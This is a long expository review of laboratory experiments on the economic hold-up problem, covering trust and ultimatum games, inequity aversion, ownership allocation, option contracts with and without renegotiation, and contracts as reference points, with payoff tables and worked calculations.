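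Dufwenberg and colleagues reply that each investor faced fewer than five takings on average, which leaves little to compare within a person. They have more data on investors' stated plans, which they collected in all 2,000 rounds. When the same investor's belief in sharing rose by ten points, their stated chance of rejecting rose by about 1.2 points, a statistically significant effect. Stated plans predicted actual choices fairly well. But the effect of beliefs is small, and participants received a flat $5 for answering these questions, so they had no financial reason to answer carefully.

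The evidence that investors punish broken promises more rests on 15 cases. A one-sided test that treats every rejection as independent gives p = 0.03, and a comparison at the level of participants gives p = 0.068. With two fewer rejections, the rejection rate would have been 53 per cent. An unplanned breakdown by gender found that men rejected more often after a broken promise and that men's plans followed their beliefs more closely, but there were so few broken promises that these findings only suggest questions for other experiments.

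The model also predicts that investors reject more readily when the partner takes $10 than when the partner takes $4, because they had hoped for more in the $10 case. For b = 2, the θ needed for the efficient equilibrium is 0.028 with the small taking and 0.011 with the large one. But investors rejected 8 of 12 small takings and 30 of 45 large ones, two thirds in both cases. Across all the games, the size of the taking had no significant effect on choices, although it had a small effect on plans once beliefs were taken into account. The price of rejecting mattered much more. Each extra dollar that the investor had to give up lowered the rejection rate by almost 20 percentage points.

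Anger is not the only possible explanation here either. An inequity-averse investor should have a fixed minimum amount that they accept, whatever anyone has promised. Of the 100 investors, 36 broke this rule by rejecting one amount and accepting the same amount or less in another round. Another 28 kept to it, 33 accepted everything and 3 faced too few different amounts to tell. This is evidence against inequity aversion as a full explanation, but not necessarily evidence for anger. Investors could also look inconsistent because they made a mistake or lost patience partway through the session, and rejections did become more common, by more than one percentage point a round. The experimenters accept that investors may also have been punishing the breach of a social norm, which their design cannot separate from frustration.

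### Do partners share from fear?

Partners' responses to the ten different payoffs give an indication. The table shows the five versions in which taking was worth an extra $10 to the partner, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts of choices.

| Left to the investor after a taking (b) | Partners who shared | Takings rejected | Partner's earnings from sharing | Partner's average earnings from taking |
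|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 89% | 89% | $9 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 73% | 67% | $8 | $6.00 |
| $3 | 60% | 53% | $7 | $7.97 |
| $4 | 35% | 38% | $6 | $9.92 |
| $5 | 21% | 17% | $5 | $12.41 |

Partners shared most where rejection was likely, and taking became more common than sharing soon after it became more profitable. Selfish partners would behave this way if they had learned how investors react, so fear of rejection explains much of the sharing. That fear was well founded when b was small, because an investor could then, for example, give up $1 to cost the partner $19.

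The threat of punishment doesn't explain all of the sharing. When b was $5, one partner in five still shared, giving up more than $7 on average. They ended up with $5 and the investor with $15, so they weren't trying to equalise earnings. In the version with b = $5 and the small taking, 70 per cent shared, although taking would have earned them almost $2 more on average. Some of these partners had promised to share, and others may have wanted to reward the investment.

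Investors were not purely calculating either. With a = 5 and b = 1, an investor could at best get back the $5 they had put in and raise the partner's earnings from $5 to $15, yet 96 of 200 invested. Of the 96 partners, 92 shared. Investors also stayed out in 67 of the 400 rounds in which b was $5, when investing could not cost them anything. They may have preferred an even $5 each to the chance that the partner would take $15.

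The rules of this experiment gave every investor the power to reject, so their only choice was whether to use it. Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, studied what happens when the investor decides whether to threaten. Their participants were 126 students in Costa Rica and 76 chief executives from the country's coffee mills, who played for stakes ten times as high as the students' stakes.

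Fehr and List used a trust game with tripled transfers, in which both players started with 10 units and the investor named the sum they wanted back. In a second version, the investor could also announce a fine of 4 units, which the partner would pay if they returned less than requested. The fine cost the investor nothing, and the investor did not receive it. Once announced, it was automatic, so it could not be a bluff, unlike the written threats in Stockholm.

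A selfish partner would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine. An investor could send 2, ask for 4 and leave both players with 12, so a selfish investor should always announce the fine. Announcing it hurt investors, however, because partners returned the least when the investor had announced the fine, more when no fine existed, and the most when the investor could have announced it and chose not to. Still, 60 per cent of the executives and 80 per cent of the students announced it.

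Fehr and List explain this by reciprocity. In their account, partners take the threat of a fine as a sign of distrust and respond as they would to an unkind act, whereas they see a decision not to threaten as a deliberate act of trust. Investors chose whether to threaten the fine, so comparing those who did with those who didn't is less clean than comparing the two versions of the game. The fine was also small. A partner who had received 30 units could keep them all by paying 4, so the threat could offend without deterring much. At Virginia Tech, a rejection left the partner with nothing. A punishment that large may work even if it causes resentment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how large it has to be.

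Zheng and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Yang describes, tried to separate the two motives more directly by splitting the hold-up game into two simpler games. A trust game shows how partners behave when they have no veto to fear, and an ultimatum game shows how they behave when there is a veto but no investment to reward. Participants first played one of these two games, then a full hold-up game in which the investor could reject the offer. Before deciding whether to invest, investors learned what their partner had done in the first game.

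Zheng and colleagues found strong evidence that reciprocity matters but too little evidence to say that veto power does. Investors invested more when they knew how the partner had behaved in the trust game. This result is about what persuades investors, and it is compatible with the finding that partners share more when an investor can punish them. Investors may also learn little from a generous offer in a plain ultimatum game, since a selfish but careful partner would make one too.

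## Experiments in which fairness did not protect investors

Hackett's experiments showed that partners reward an investment only if they can see it. But a partner who cannot see the investment also cannot tell how much there is to take, which should protect the investor if the players are selfish.

### Hiding the investment

Suppose a job is worth 40 without an investment and 100 with one, and the investment costs 30. The partner makes a single demand, and the deal falls through if the demand exceeds what the job is worth. A selfish partner who can see the investment demands everything, so nobody invests.

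This pattern does not hold if the partner cannot see the investment. A partner who was sure that nobody invested would demand 40, and an investor could then spend 30 and keep 60. If everybody invested, the partner would demand 100. The only stable pattern is for both sides to vary their choices. Let p be the chance that the investor invests and q the chance that the partner demands 40. The partner is indifferent between the two demands when 100p = 40, and the investor is indifferent about investing when 60q = 30. The investor therefore invests 40 per cent of the time, and the partner demands 40 half of the time.

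The pair still earns only 40 on average, the same as when the partner can see everything. Three times in ten, the partner demands 100 for a job worth only 40, and these failed deals cancel out the gain from the extra investment. In *Price-setting power vs. private information*, Sloof (2008) cites a stronger result, Gul's 2001 proof that hold-up disappears if the partner can make repeated offers in quick succession.

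Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2007), in *Does Making Specific Investments Unobservable Boost Investment Incentives?*, tested whether this protection outweighs the loss of reciprocity. They varied the cost of investing and whether the partner could see the investor's choice. Yang reports that hiding the investment raised investment when the cost was intermediate or high, but had no significant effect when the cost was low. Partners who saw that the investor had kept the money always demanded everything, while those who saw an investment left the investor enough to cover its cost.

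The experimenters argue that fairness and reciprocity already give people a good reason to invest when the cost is low. Repaying a cost of 10 out of 100 is cheap, so an investor can expect many partners to do it. Repaying a cost of 55 takes more than half of the money, so an investor with a high cost may do better if the partner has to guess.

Yang concludes that showing the investment is a better remedy than hiding it when costs are low. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because visible and hidden investments did about equally well at low costs. The goodwill from showing an investment may have offset the loss of protection from hiding it.

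Accounts of the experiment differ on whether investors could refuse the partner's division. Yang classifies it as a dictator game, in which they cannot, but elsewhere lists it among the ultimatum games and mentions that players rejected low offers. Sloof, who ran it with Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, writes that the partner "dictates the division". The theory suggests that an excessive demand could fail, since hiding the investment would not help otherwise, but either the investor's refusal or the rules could have caused the failure. If investors could also refuse when the investment was visible, some partners may have covered its cost out of caution.

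### Secrets that did not help

In the 2008 experiment, Sloof studied private information about something other than the investment. The participants were 160 students in Amsterdam. A buyer and a seller could trade an item. An investment of I cost I² and made the item worth 4,000 + 100I to the buyer, so the efficient investment was 50. The seller had an even chance of having another customer who would pay 4,000. One side then named a price, which the other could only accept or refuse.

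In one case, the seller invests and the buyer names the price. A selfish buyer who knows about the other customer offers 4,000 if there is one and nothing if there isn't, so the seller gains nothing by investing. If only the seller knows, the buyer has to guess. Offering nothing loses the sale half of the time, at an average cost of 50I, where I is the investment, while offering 4,000 wastes 2,000 on average. The buyer therefore offers 4,000 once I reaches 40. By investing 40, the seller earns 4,000 − 1,600 = 2,400, compared with 2,000 on average without investing. Keeping the information private should therefore raise the seller's investment from 0 to 40.

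Private information had no effect on investment, although theory predicted that it would reduce investment from 50 to 25 when the buyer invested and named the price. Buyers and sellers both invested more when they could set the price themselves. Sloof finds the results roughly consistent with inequity aversion and doubts that private information can replace bargaining power as a remedy for hold-up.

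Sloof also describes a 2005 experiment in which Ellingsen and Johannesson let the investor make the ultimatum offer and, in one version, hid the investor's cost from the partner. A partner who does not know the cost might refuse a fair offer for fear of being exploited, which could deter investors with high costs. Investment rates did not differ significantly between the versions, so this fear seems to have had little effect on investment.

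### When the investor makes the offer

If everyone is selfish, an investor who makes an ultimatum offer is safe from hold-up, because the other player will accept an offer of almost nothing. An experiment with 96 participants at a British university showed that hold-up can return when the other player demands a fair share.

Half of the participants were investors and half were responders. An investor could propose a division of 200 tokens, with a fallback of 40 if the responder refused, or give up the fallback and propose a division of 240 tokens. A responder who refused got nothing in either case. Thirty tokens were worth £1, and offers had to be multiples of 20.

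In this experiment, the relationship-specific investment is giving up the fallback. A self-interested investor would give it up, offer 20 and keep 220, but only 22 of the 48 investors did so.

To see why someone might not, let M be the total and C the fallback. For a responder with Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of being behind, accepting an offer of y is worth y − α(M − 2y). Refusing is worth −αC, because the investor still collects the fallback. The responder accepts if

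y ≥ α(M − C) / (1 + 2α).

The responder's minimum is a fixed share of M − C, the amount above the fallback. M − C is 160 without the investment and 240 with it, so investing raises the minimum.

An investor who knew α exactly would offer the minimum and still gain 40/(1 + 2α) by investing. So with these payoffs, dislike of inequality cannot deter an investor who knows the responder's preferences, but it could if the investment were less productive. For example, if investing added only 15 tokens to the total, an investor facing a responder with α = 1 would do better to keep the fallback.

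Real investors have to guess. Let σ be the share of M − C that the investor offers and p(σ) the chance that the responder accepts it. The investor's average earnings are

C + p(σ)(1 − σ)(M − C).

The best σ is the same in both cases because M − C only scales the last term. If K is the highest value of p(σ)(1 − σ), the investor compares 40 + 160K with 240K and stays out if K is below one half. An investor who offers 40 per cent therefore stays out if the chance of acceptance, p, is below 5/6, because 0.6p is then below 0.5.

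| | Keeps the fallback | Invests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to divide | 200 | 240 |
| Investor's payment if the responder refuses | 40 | 0 |
| Investor's earnings from an accepted offer of 20 | 180 | 220 |
| Investor's earnings from an accepted 40% offer | 136 | 144 |
| Responder's earnings from an accepted 40% offer | 64 | 96 |
| Investor's average if 80% accept the 40% offer | 116.8 | 115.2 |
| Responder's average if 80% accept the 40% offer | 51.2 | 76.8 |

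Investing adds 40 tokens to the total, but 32 of them go to the responder. The investor risks losing 40 to gain 8, which is profitable on average only if at least five responders in six accept.

The last two rows use the experimenters' own rough figures for a typical offer and its chance of acceptance. On those figures, the responder collects the whole gain from investing, and the investor ends up about 5 pence worse off. So the experiment is good evidence that demands for fairness can take away the return on an investment. It is weaker evidence that they deter people, because a difference of 5 pence gives investors little reason to prefer either option, and 22 out of 48 is close to what random choice would produce. The comments that participants wrote afterwards do suggest some caution, since investors who kept the fallback mostly described it as the safer choice.

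### No credit for giving up the fallback

A responder who appreciated the investment might have accepted less from someone who had made it. To test this, the experimenters had everyone first play four ordinary ultimatum games, including the same two divisions, in which the rules set the fallback. Responders said which offers they would accept in each game, then did the same for each of the investor's possible choices.

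Of the 48 responders, 35 set the same minimum for the 240 tokens whether or not the investor had chosen that game, and the average minimum did not differ significantly between the two cases. Investors apparently expected this, since 17 of the 22 who invested made the same offer as in the ordinary game.

Because people who have just answered the same question may repeat themselves, the experimenters invited the participants back about two months later to play only the game with the choice. Of the 41 investors who returned, 19 gave up the fallback, almost the same proportion as before. This time responders accepted less when dividing the 240 tokens. Reciprocity would have that effect, but investors also offered less, and everyone had played before.

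The responders may have ignored the investment because it suited them. To test this, the experimenters asked 42 new people with no money at stake in the division which offers a responder should, in fairness, accept. Their answers were almost the same whether or not the investor had chosen the game. Only one person commented on the investor's choice, and that person wanted to punish investors who had kept the fallback. Self-serving bias is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these people were entered in a prize draw rather than paid according to their answers.

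The observers' standard would nevertheless have protected investors. The observers thought a responder should accept about 31 per cent of the total in every game. If an arbitrator had imposed that share, the investor would have kept about 166 tokens after investing and 138 without investing. Responders in the experiment, however, settled for a smaller share of the total when the investor had a fallback, which made the fallback worth keeping.

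The experimenters deliberately left little room for reciprocity. The investment added only as much to the total as it removed from the investor's fallback, whereas the standard trust game triples whatever the investor sends. The form of the sacrifice may also matter. In Stockholm, the investor lost 60 kronor whatever the proposer did, and many proposers repaid the money. In the British game, the investor loses the 40 tokens only if the responder refuses, so a responder who means to accept may see nothing to repay. The experimenters suggest testing whether a direct payment would produce more reciprocity.

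### Paying for a better fallback

Investors can also spend money to improve their fallback option, as when a supplier courts a second customer only to get a better price from the first. This spending does not increase what the supplier and the first customer can earn together, but it should pay off against a selfish partner, who has to offer at least what the supplier could get elsewhere.

Yang describes an experiment by Morita and Servátka (2018) in which the partner's offers rose with the size of the investor's outside option if the investor had not spent money on it, but fell as the option grew if the investor had. Yang reads this as evidence that partners see the spending as opportunistic, at least when the outside option is large, and lose some of their goodwill.

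Suppose a partner would offer 50 out of 100 to an investor with a fallback of 10. If the investor pays to raise the fallback to 40, a partner who resents this might offer only the 40 needed for a deal, so the investor would have paid to earn less. An investor who relies on a partner's goodwill therefore has to weigh each improvement in bargaining position against the goodwill they may lose. This risk does not arise with a selfish partner, who has no goodwill to begin with.

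### A classroom game that followed backward induction

*A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem* (Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller, 2010) describes a classroom game in which students behaved much more as self-interest predicts. An investor can buy equipment that brings in 1,500 but works with only one supplier. The supplier can then raise the price by 750. The investor can either pay the higher price or change supplier, which wastes the equipment and costs the original supplier 1,000 in lost business.

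The equipment costs 500 in the first half of the game and 1,000 in the second. Under backward induction, the supplier always raises the price and the investor always pays it. Investing is still worthwhile at the lower cost, but not at the higher one. Nine pairs of undergraduates, reshuffled at random, played ten rounds of each half.

| Outcome | Investor / supplier earn, cost 500 | Times | Investor / supplier earn, cost 1,000 | Times |
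|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0 / 0 | 3 | 0 / 0 | 61 |
| Supplier keeps the price | 1,000 / 0 | 3 | 500 / 0 | 2 |
| Supplier raises it, investor pays | 250 / 750 | 68 | −250 / 750 | 3 |
| Supplier raises it, investor leaves | −500 / −1,000 | 16 | −1,000 / −1,000 | 24 |

The predicted outcome occurred in 68 of 90 cases in the first half and 61 of 90 in the second. The Economics Network's *Case 3*, a short guide to the game for lecturers, contrasts this with ultimatum and trust games, where backward induction predicts behavior poorly.

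The supplier's options explain part of the difference. The supplier could raise the price to earn 750, or keep it and earn nothing while the investor made a profit. In the first half, the investor would earn 250 with a price rise and 1,000 without one. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that even a very fair-minded supplier who expects the investor to pay the higher price will raise it, because keeping the original price leaves the supplier behind. The supplier had no way to share the gain evenly, but the partner in Dufwenberg and colleagues' Arizona game could choose $5 each.

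The last move also fits backward induction less well than the totals suggest. Investors who faced a higher price left the supplier 16 times out of 84 in the first half and 24 times out of 27 in the second, although leaving cost them 750 each time. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, leaving is worthwhile in the second half for anyone with α above 0.75, but in the first half only if α is at least 1.5 + β. People who were willing to punish were probably also more likely to keep investing after the cost rose.

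In the second half, suppliers raised the price 27 times out of 29, even though the punishments meant that raising it lost them about 800 on average and leaving it alone would have lost them nothing. They may have learned in the first half that raising the price pays, since it earned them about 420 on average then. The game is a teaching exercise with 18 players, and Balkenborg and colleagues designed it so that students would first learn to expect a hold-up. It shows how quickly people can learn to exploit investors when no fair alternative is available, but provides little evidence of how common fairness is.

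### A partner with something to lose

Haruvy and colleagues (2019) found conditions in which fairness and reputation did support investment. Ninety-six participants played 100 rounds with partners who changed at random. The supplier could invest by paying 4 to make a product. If the supplier stayed out, both players got 2. The product was good four times in five, but only the buyer could see whether it was. The buyer then offered a high price of 9 or a low price of 5.5, and the supplier accepted or refused.

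| Outcome after investing | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, high price | 5 | 5 |
| Good product, low price, accepted | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Poor product, low price, accepted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Low price, refused, when refusal cannot hurt the buyer | 1 | 9 if good, 2 if poor |
| Low price, refused, when refusal hurts the buyer | 1 | 1 |

A selfish buyer always offers the low price, so a selfish supplier stays out. In one version, the buyer earned slightly more if the supplier refused a low price than if the supplier accepted it. In another, refusing reduced both players' payoffs to 1. A third version used the same payoffs as the first but showed suppliers how often their next buyer had paid the high price.

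Buyers paid the high price for good products significantly more often when refusal could hurt them (p = 0.004) and when suppliers could see the buyers' record (p = 0.002). Suppliers also invested more in both versions, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.080 and p = 0.086). Each test compares only four groups of eight players with four other groups.

The refusals work much as they did in the Arizona experiment, except that a low price can be honest. Accepting a low price for a good product leaves the supplier 7 behind the buyer, while refusing it makes the two equal at a cost to the supplier of 0.5. A supplier who was sure that the product was good would refuse if α was above 0.07. But if buyers pay the high price three quarters of the time that the product is good, half of all low prices are for poor products, and the supplier would refuse only if α was above about 0.14. Honest buyers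 thus make suppliers less likely to refuse low prices from dishonest ones.

Even a selfish buyer with a visible record has a reason to pay well now, so that suppliers will invest later. In the version with visible records, fair prices became less common over the last 20 rounds, as one would expect if some buyers were paying well to protect a record that would soon lose its value. Buyers did not earn significantly more with a visible record than without one.

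Investors also needed much less fairness than in the Stockholm game, where investing was profitable only if at least three in four proposers offered 80. A supplier who invests risks only 0.5, so a high price in one round out of seven is enough to break even. This low risk makes it easier to understand why some suppliers invested even when refusal could not hurt the buyer and nobody had a record.

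The British game and this one are consistent because different players answered the ultimatum. A dislike of unequal outcomes makes refusal credible and so raises the offers that the responding player receives. That player was the investor in Haruvy and colleagues' game but the other player in the British game, where the same dislike therefore lowered the return on investing.

### From students to firms

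Yang warns that the students who play these games may behave differently from people in real transactions.

Engel and Helland (2024), in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, first tested 200 people in Bonn, most of them students, and then repeated the experiment online with people aged 30 or over who said they had negotiating experience. Participants held a contract that had an 80 per cent chance of paying 100 tokens and otherwise paid 10, and named the lowest price at which they would give it up. In one version, bad luck alone caused the loss, while in others bad luck gave another participant the chance to take 90 tokens from them.

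The contract is worth at least as much when a loss also depends on another person's choice as it is with bad luck alone, because the other person may choose not to take the money. But students asked less for it when the other person had not made a deal with them, which suggests that they disliked the prospect of someone harming them on purpose. When both sides had agreed to the contract, the students' average price was about the same as with bad luck alone, but more than a third of online participants lowered theirs. Engel and Helland suspect that the students counted on one another as members of a community, whereas the online participants faced strangers from around the world.

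This evidence suggests that students in a laboratory may trust each other more than strangers in business would. Broad samples of the population contain fewer selfish people than student samples do, which points the other way, but the two biases may not cancel out. Engel and Helland's online group differed from the students in age, experience and setting, so their results do not show which difference mattered. The closest this literature comes to a test on business people is Fehr and List's game with coffee-mill executives, who were less inclined than students to threaten their partners with a fine.

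The size of the stakes probably matters more for some motives than for others. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, multiplying every amount by a thousand changes nobody's choice, because the gains and the differences between players' payoffs grow in proportion. Ellingsen and Johannesson estimated that the discomfort of breaking one's word was equivalent to losing 24 kronor. If that amount were fixed, it would deter few people with a million to gain, but the discomfort may be greater when more is at stake. Large sums also make cautious people more reluctant to gamble on a partner's fairness, which makes investment harder to sustain.

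Most of the experiments paired strangers who would not knowingly meet again, whereas firms often deal with the same partner for years. Balkenborg and colleagues point out that leaving a supplier who raises the price can make sense when the game repeats or the investor has a reputation, and Haruvy and colleagues' results support this. Engel and Helland note that Williamson was first interested in long-standing relationships between partners who know each other well, so experiments with anonymous strangers may exaggerate the danger of hold-up in those relationships.

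For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often firms suffer hold-up. The comparisons should apply more widely, because the experimenters changed one condition at a time. Outside the laboratory, too, it is likely to matter who can refuse, how much refusal hurts each side and how much of the investor's cost the partner can see.

A long relationship does not always protect investors either. Balkenborg and colleagues describe a dispute during the building of the Channel Tunnel, where the contractor had agreed to supply the fittings at a fixed price. New fire rules and the railways' demand for more trains then raised the contractor's costs. The contractor slowed down the work, and the client, Eurotunnel, responded by delaying its payments. Eurotunnel lost revenue with every month the work was delayed, and it eventually gave in. The two sides had worked together for years under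 detailed contracts, but the tunnel was a single project, and neither could count on another to make up for what it conceded.

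## Ownership and contracts: Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, and Hoppe and Schmitz

The Channel Tunnel contract fixed the price of the fittings, but the contractor could still put pressure on Eurotunnel by working slowly. Two parties who cannot foresee every such tactic can at least agree on a few simple things before anyone invests, such as who will own the result or at what price one side may buy it. Theories that assume selfish players predict which of these arrangements will protect an investment, but in the laboratory, people often invested under arrangements that should have failed according to these theories.

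### Who owns the project

Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt had students in Munich decide who would own a joint project and then invest in it. Their 2005 paper, *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*, appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 2008.

Player A decides about ownership. Player B then invests between 1 and 10 units. A sees B's investment before choosing from the same range. Each unit costs the player who invests it 12 tokens and adds 22 to the proceeds, so the pair earns the most if both invest 10, a total of 200 tokens (€6). In the table, a and b are the units that A and B invest, and w is a fixed wage.

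| | A's earnings | B's earnings | Selfish players invest | Pair earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | 11(a + b) − 12a | 11(a + b) − 12b | 1 and 1 | 20 |
| A owns, B is an employee | 22(a + b) − 12a − w | w − 12b | A 10, B 1 | 110 |

Under joint ownership, a unit of investment costs a player 12 tokens and returns 11, so selfish players invest only the compulsory unit. A sole owner receives the full 22 and invests 10 units, while the employee earns the same wage whatever they invest and so invests 1. Sole ownership is therefore better for selfish players, though the surplus is still well short of 200. This fits the theory that Grossman and Hart began, in which joint ownership is rarely optimal.

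In one version of the experiment, A and B started as equal owners, and A could offer to sell B the other half. In another, A started as the sole owner and could either give B half of the project or offer B a job at a fixed wage. If B turned the offer down, both got nothing. Each student played ten rounds, always with a new anonymous partner.

| | Starting as equal owners | Starting with A as sole owner |
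|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 470 | 230 |
| A chose joint ownership | 300 (64%) | 187 (81%) |
| B's average investment under joint ownership | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| A's average investment under joint ownership | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Earnings of A and B under joint ownership | 77.5 and 66.4 | 91.4 and 62.9 |
| Earnings of A and B when A chose otherwise | 67.9 and 12.8 | 55.0 and 44.5 |

Most A players preferred joint ownership, and both players earned more under it. B had good reason to invest because many A players matched B's investment. In the first version, an extra unit from B raised A's investment by 0.89 units on average. B therefore gained about 8.8 tokens (11 × 1.89 − 12) from that unit, but would have lost 1 token if A had not responded.

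The alternatives worked badly. When B bought A's half, B nearly always invested 10, but A invested the minimum in 85 of 118 cases. B then earns 122 tokens minus the price, which averaged 121. The sale was attractive only to a buyer who expected the seller to keep investing, and Fehr and colleagues conclude that it depended on fooling B. B also refused nearly a third of the offers, and the average asking price in those was 177. When A kept the whole project and hired B, B invested 1.3 units on average.

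In a third version, if B refused to buy A's half, the pair went back to joint ownership and the round continued. Pairs ended up as joint owners in 82 per cent of the 240 rounds, but A had tried to sell in more than half of the 240 and chose joint ownership outright in only 106 (44 per cent). After a refused sale, A invested only 3.9 units and B 6.3, compared with 6.1 and 7.0 when A had made no offer. The A players who tried to sell may have been more selfish to begin with, or the refusal may have annoyed them.

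### Selfish people invest first and fair people repay

Neither a wholly selfish population nor a wholly fair one would behave like this. If everybody had a β above one half in Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, and so preferred equal earnings to earning more than their partner, ownership would make no difference. Joint owners would match each other's investments. A sole owner would offer a wage of 220, half the maximum proceeds, and the employee would invest 10 in return.

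Fehr and colleagues therefore assume that 60 per cent of people are selfish and 40 per cent are fair-minded, and that nobody knows which kind they face. Under joint ownership, a selfish A invests 1 and a fair-minded A matches B. Let p be the chance that A is selfish. Another unit from B then loses 1 token with probability p and gains 10 otherwise, so B's average gain is

10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p.

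With p = 0.6, B gains an average of 3.4 tokens per unit invested, so a selfish B invests the maximum. A fair-minded B also dislikes falling behind, and each unit puts B another 12 tokens behind a selfish A. If α is 2, as Fehr and colleagues assume, this feels like losing 24 tokens. The average gain falls to 10 − 35p, or −11, so a fair-minded B invests the minimum. Selfish people therefore take the risk of investing first, and it is worth taking because some of the people they face are fair-minded.

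Under joint ownership, A can reward B for investing, because A's own investment also pays B. A sole owner's investment pays only the owner, so the owner cannot reward a hard-working employee once the wage is set. A generous wage would persuade a fair-minded employee to invest, but a selfish employee would keep the wage and invest nothing.

This explains why A prefers joint ownership, but it predicts much less investment than the students made. On these assumptions, B should invest 6.4 units on average and A 3.2. Two fifths of the B players should invest the minimum, but only 14 per cent did in the first version. In the model, joint ownership is not always better for the pair. If an owner pays a wage of 56, the lowest that both kinds of employee accept, the pair earns 110 tokens in total, compared with an average of 96 under joint ownership. A selfish A still prefers joint ownership, but only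 by 69 tokens to 66.

The simplest fix is to assume fewer selfish people. A invested the minimum in 28 per cent of the jointly owned projects in the first version and 31 per cent in the second. If p is 0.3, the average gain for a selfish B is 6.7 tokens a unit, and even a fair-minded B is close to indifferent. The 60 and 40 per cent figures came from other experiments, in which sharing usually cost more than it did here.

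Joint ownership may not work as well in larger groups, which Fehr and colleagues did not test, because sharing would cost each owner more. With two owners, one who matches a partner's unit gets back 11 of the 12 tokens. With five equal owners and the same returns, each would get back 4.4 tokens and lose 7.6. Fehr and Schmidt's function for groups averages the comparisons with the other members, so someone with β = 0.6 values catching up with the others at 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 tokens a unit. This person would match everyone else's investment in a group of four, where a unit costs them 6.5 tokens, but not in a group of five. In a group of three, one owner who visibly invests the minimum is enough to stop a fair-minded owner from matching the other, because matching would put them behind the free rider. Fairness may therefore sustain investment in a firm with two partners but not reliably in a firm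 with ten.

### The option to buy

Ownership determines who collects the proceeds, but a contract can instead settle the price. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested several ways of doing this in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* They report 960 participants, compared with 490 in the working paper by Hoppe-Fischer and Schmitz (2009). The rules and counts below come from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), who replayed the game with language model agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

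An investor sells a product that is worth €10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The investor can spend €8 to adapt it, which raises its value to the buyer to €22 and creates a net gain of €4. The buyer sees whether the investor has adapted the product but cannot prove it in court. First, both sides decide whether to take part or sign the contract on offer, and both get nothing if either declines.

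| Treatment | What happens after the investment decision | Self-interested prediction | Pairs with an investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer names a price, investor accepts or refuses | No investment | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at €15 | No investment | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option contract | Buyer may buy at €15, otherwise there is no sale | Investment | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
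| Option with renegotiation | Buyer may buy at €15, or decline and name another price | No investment | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

Pairs in which one side declined to take part count as pairs without an investment.

**No contract.** This is the familiar game that ends with an ultimatum, in which a selfish buyer offers next to nothing. A fair-minded buyer would pay €5 for the ordinary product and €15 for the adapted one, which leaves both sides with €7. If selfish buyers pay nothing, an investor who cares only about money gains from investing only when at least eight buyers in ten are fair-minded. As in Stockholm, many more people invested than Fehr and Schmidt's distribution would justify.

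Under the fixed-price contract, the investor receives €15 whether or not they adapt the product, so a selfish investor saves the €8 cost of adapting it. A buyer who expects this refuses to sign, because they would pay €15 for something worth €10. The contract has moved the risk from the investor to the buyer. An investor with β above 0.4 would adapt the product anyway, because that replaces a €20 gap in earnings with equal earnings of €7. But a buyer who cares only about money should sign only if at least five investors in twelve, or 42 per cent, would do so. The share of such people in Fehr and Schmidt's table is 40 per cent, so it is not surprising that this treatment had the lowest rate.

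Under the option contract, the buyer will pay €15 for a product worth €22 but not for one worth €10. The investor therefore earns €7 by adapting the product and nothing by not adapting it, so the incentive to invest doesn't depend on anyone being fair.

**Option with renegotiation.** The option protects the investor only because a buyer who declines it gets nothing. If the buyer can decline and then offer €1, a selfish investor accepts, because the €8 is already spent. The buyer then earns €21 instead of the €7 from using the option, so a selfish buyer never uses it, and the pair is in the same position as without a contract. Yao and colleagues point out that theorists had found options to be more robust when an investment raises the investor's own gain from trade. Here it raises only the buyer's gain, and in that case a contract open to renegotiation may be no better than no contract.

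Renegotiation lowered the investment rate from 91 to 67 per cent. That was still 26 percentage points above the rate without a contract, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

A taste for fairness does not obviously explain this difference. Without a contract, a buyer can still pay €15 by offering it, and with the renegotiable option, a buyer can still pay €1 by declining the option. The option gives the buyer no new prices to choose from, so a player who cares only about the final division of money should behave the same in both treatments. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that the standard models of social preferences all have this problem, and suggest that the contract may have changed what the two sides felt entitled to.

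### Contracts as reference points

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore propose that people judge what they get against what their contract permits. Someone who gets less than they feel entitled to does the job grudgingly, which Hart and Moore call shading. A contract that leaves the price open lets the parties adapt to events, but gives one of them reason to feel cheated. A fixed price avoids this resentment but may make trade impossible when costs change.

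If this idea applies to the renegotiable option, the investor would expect €15 and the buyer would feel they ought to pay it. The investor might then see an offer of €1 as a breach of an understanding and refuse it out of anger, whereas without a contract the same offer would merely seem low.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested Hart and Moore's idea directly with 328 students in Zurich. They left out relationship-specific investment and studied only how people react to prices inside and outside a contract. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a range of prices. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The top of the range was 140.

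The product cost the seller 20 to make four times in five and 80 otherwise. A fixed price was always too low to cover the high cost, so when the cost was high there was no trade and both sides received 10. With a price range, the buyer chose the price after learning the cost. The seller could then deliver normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or pay an extra 5 to deliver low quality, worth 100.

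Selfish sellers would never pay to spoil the product, so selfish buyers would always pay the lowest price allowed. These buyers would prefer the price range, which would earn them 93 on average, to the fixed price, which would earn them 86.

| | Fixed price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | no trade | 70% |
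| Buyers' average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
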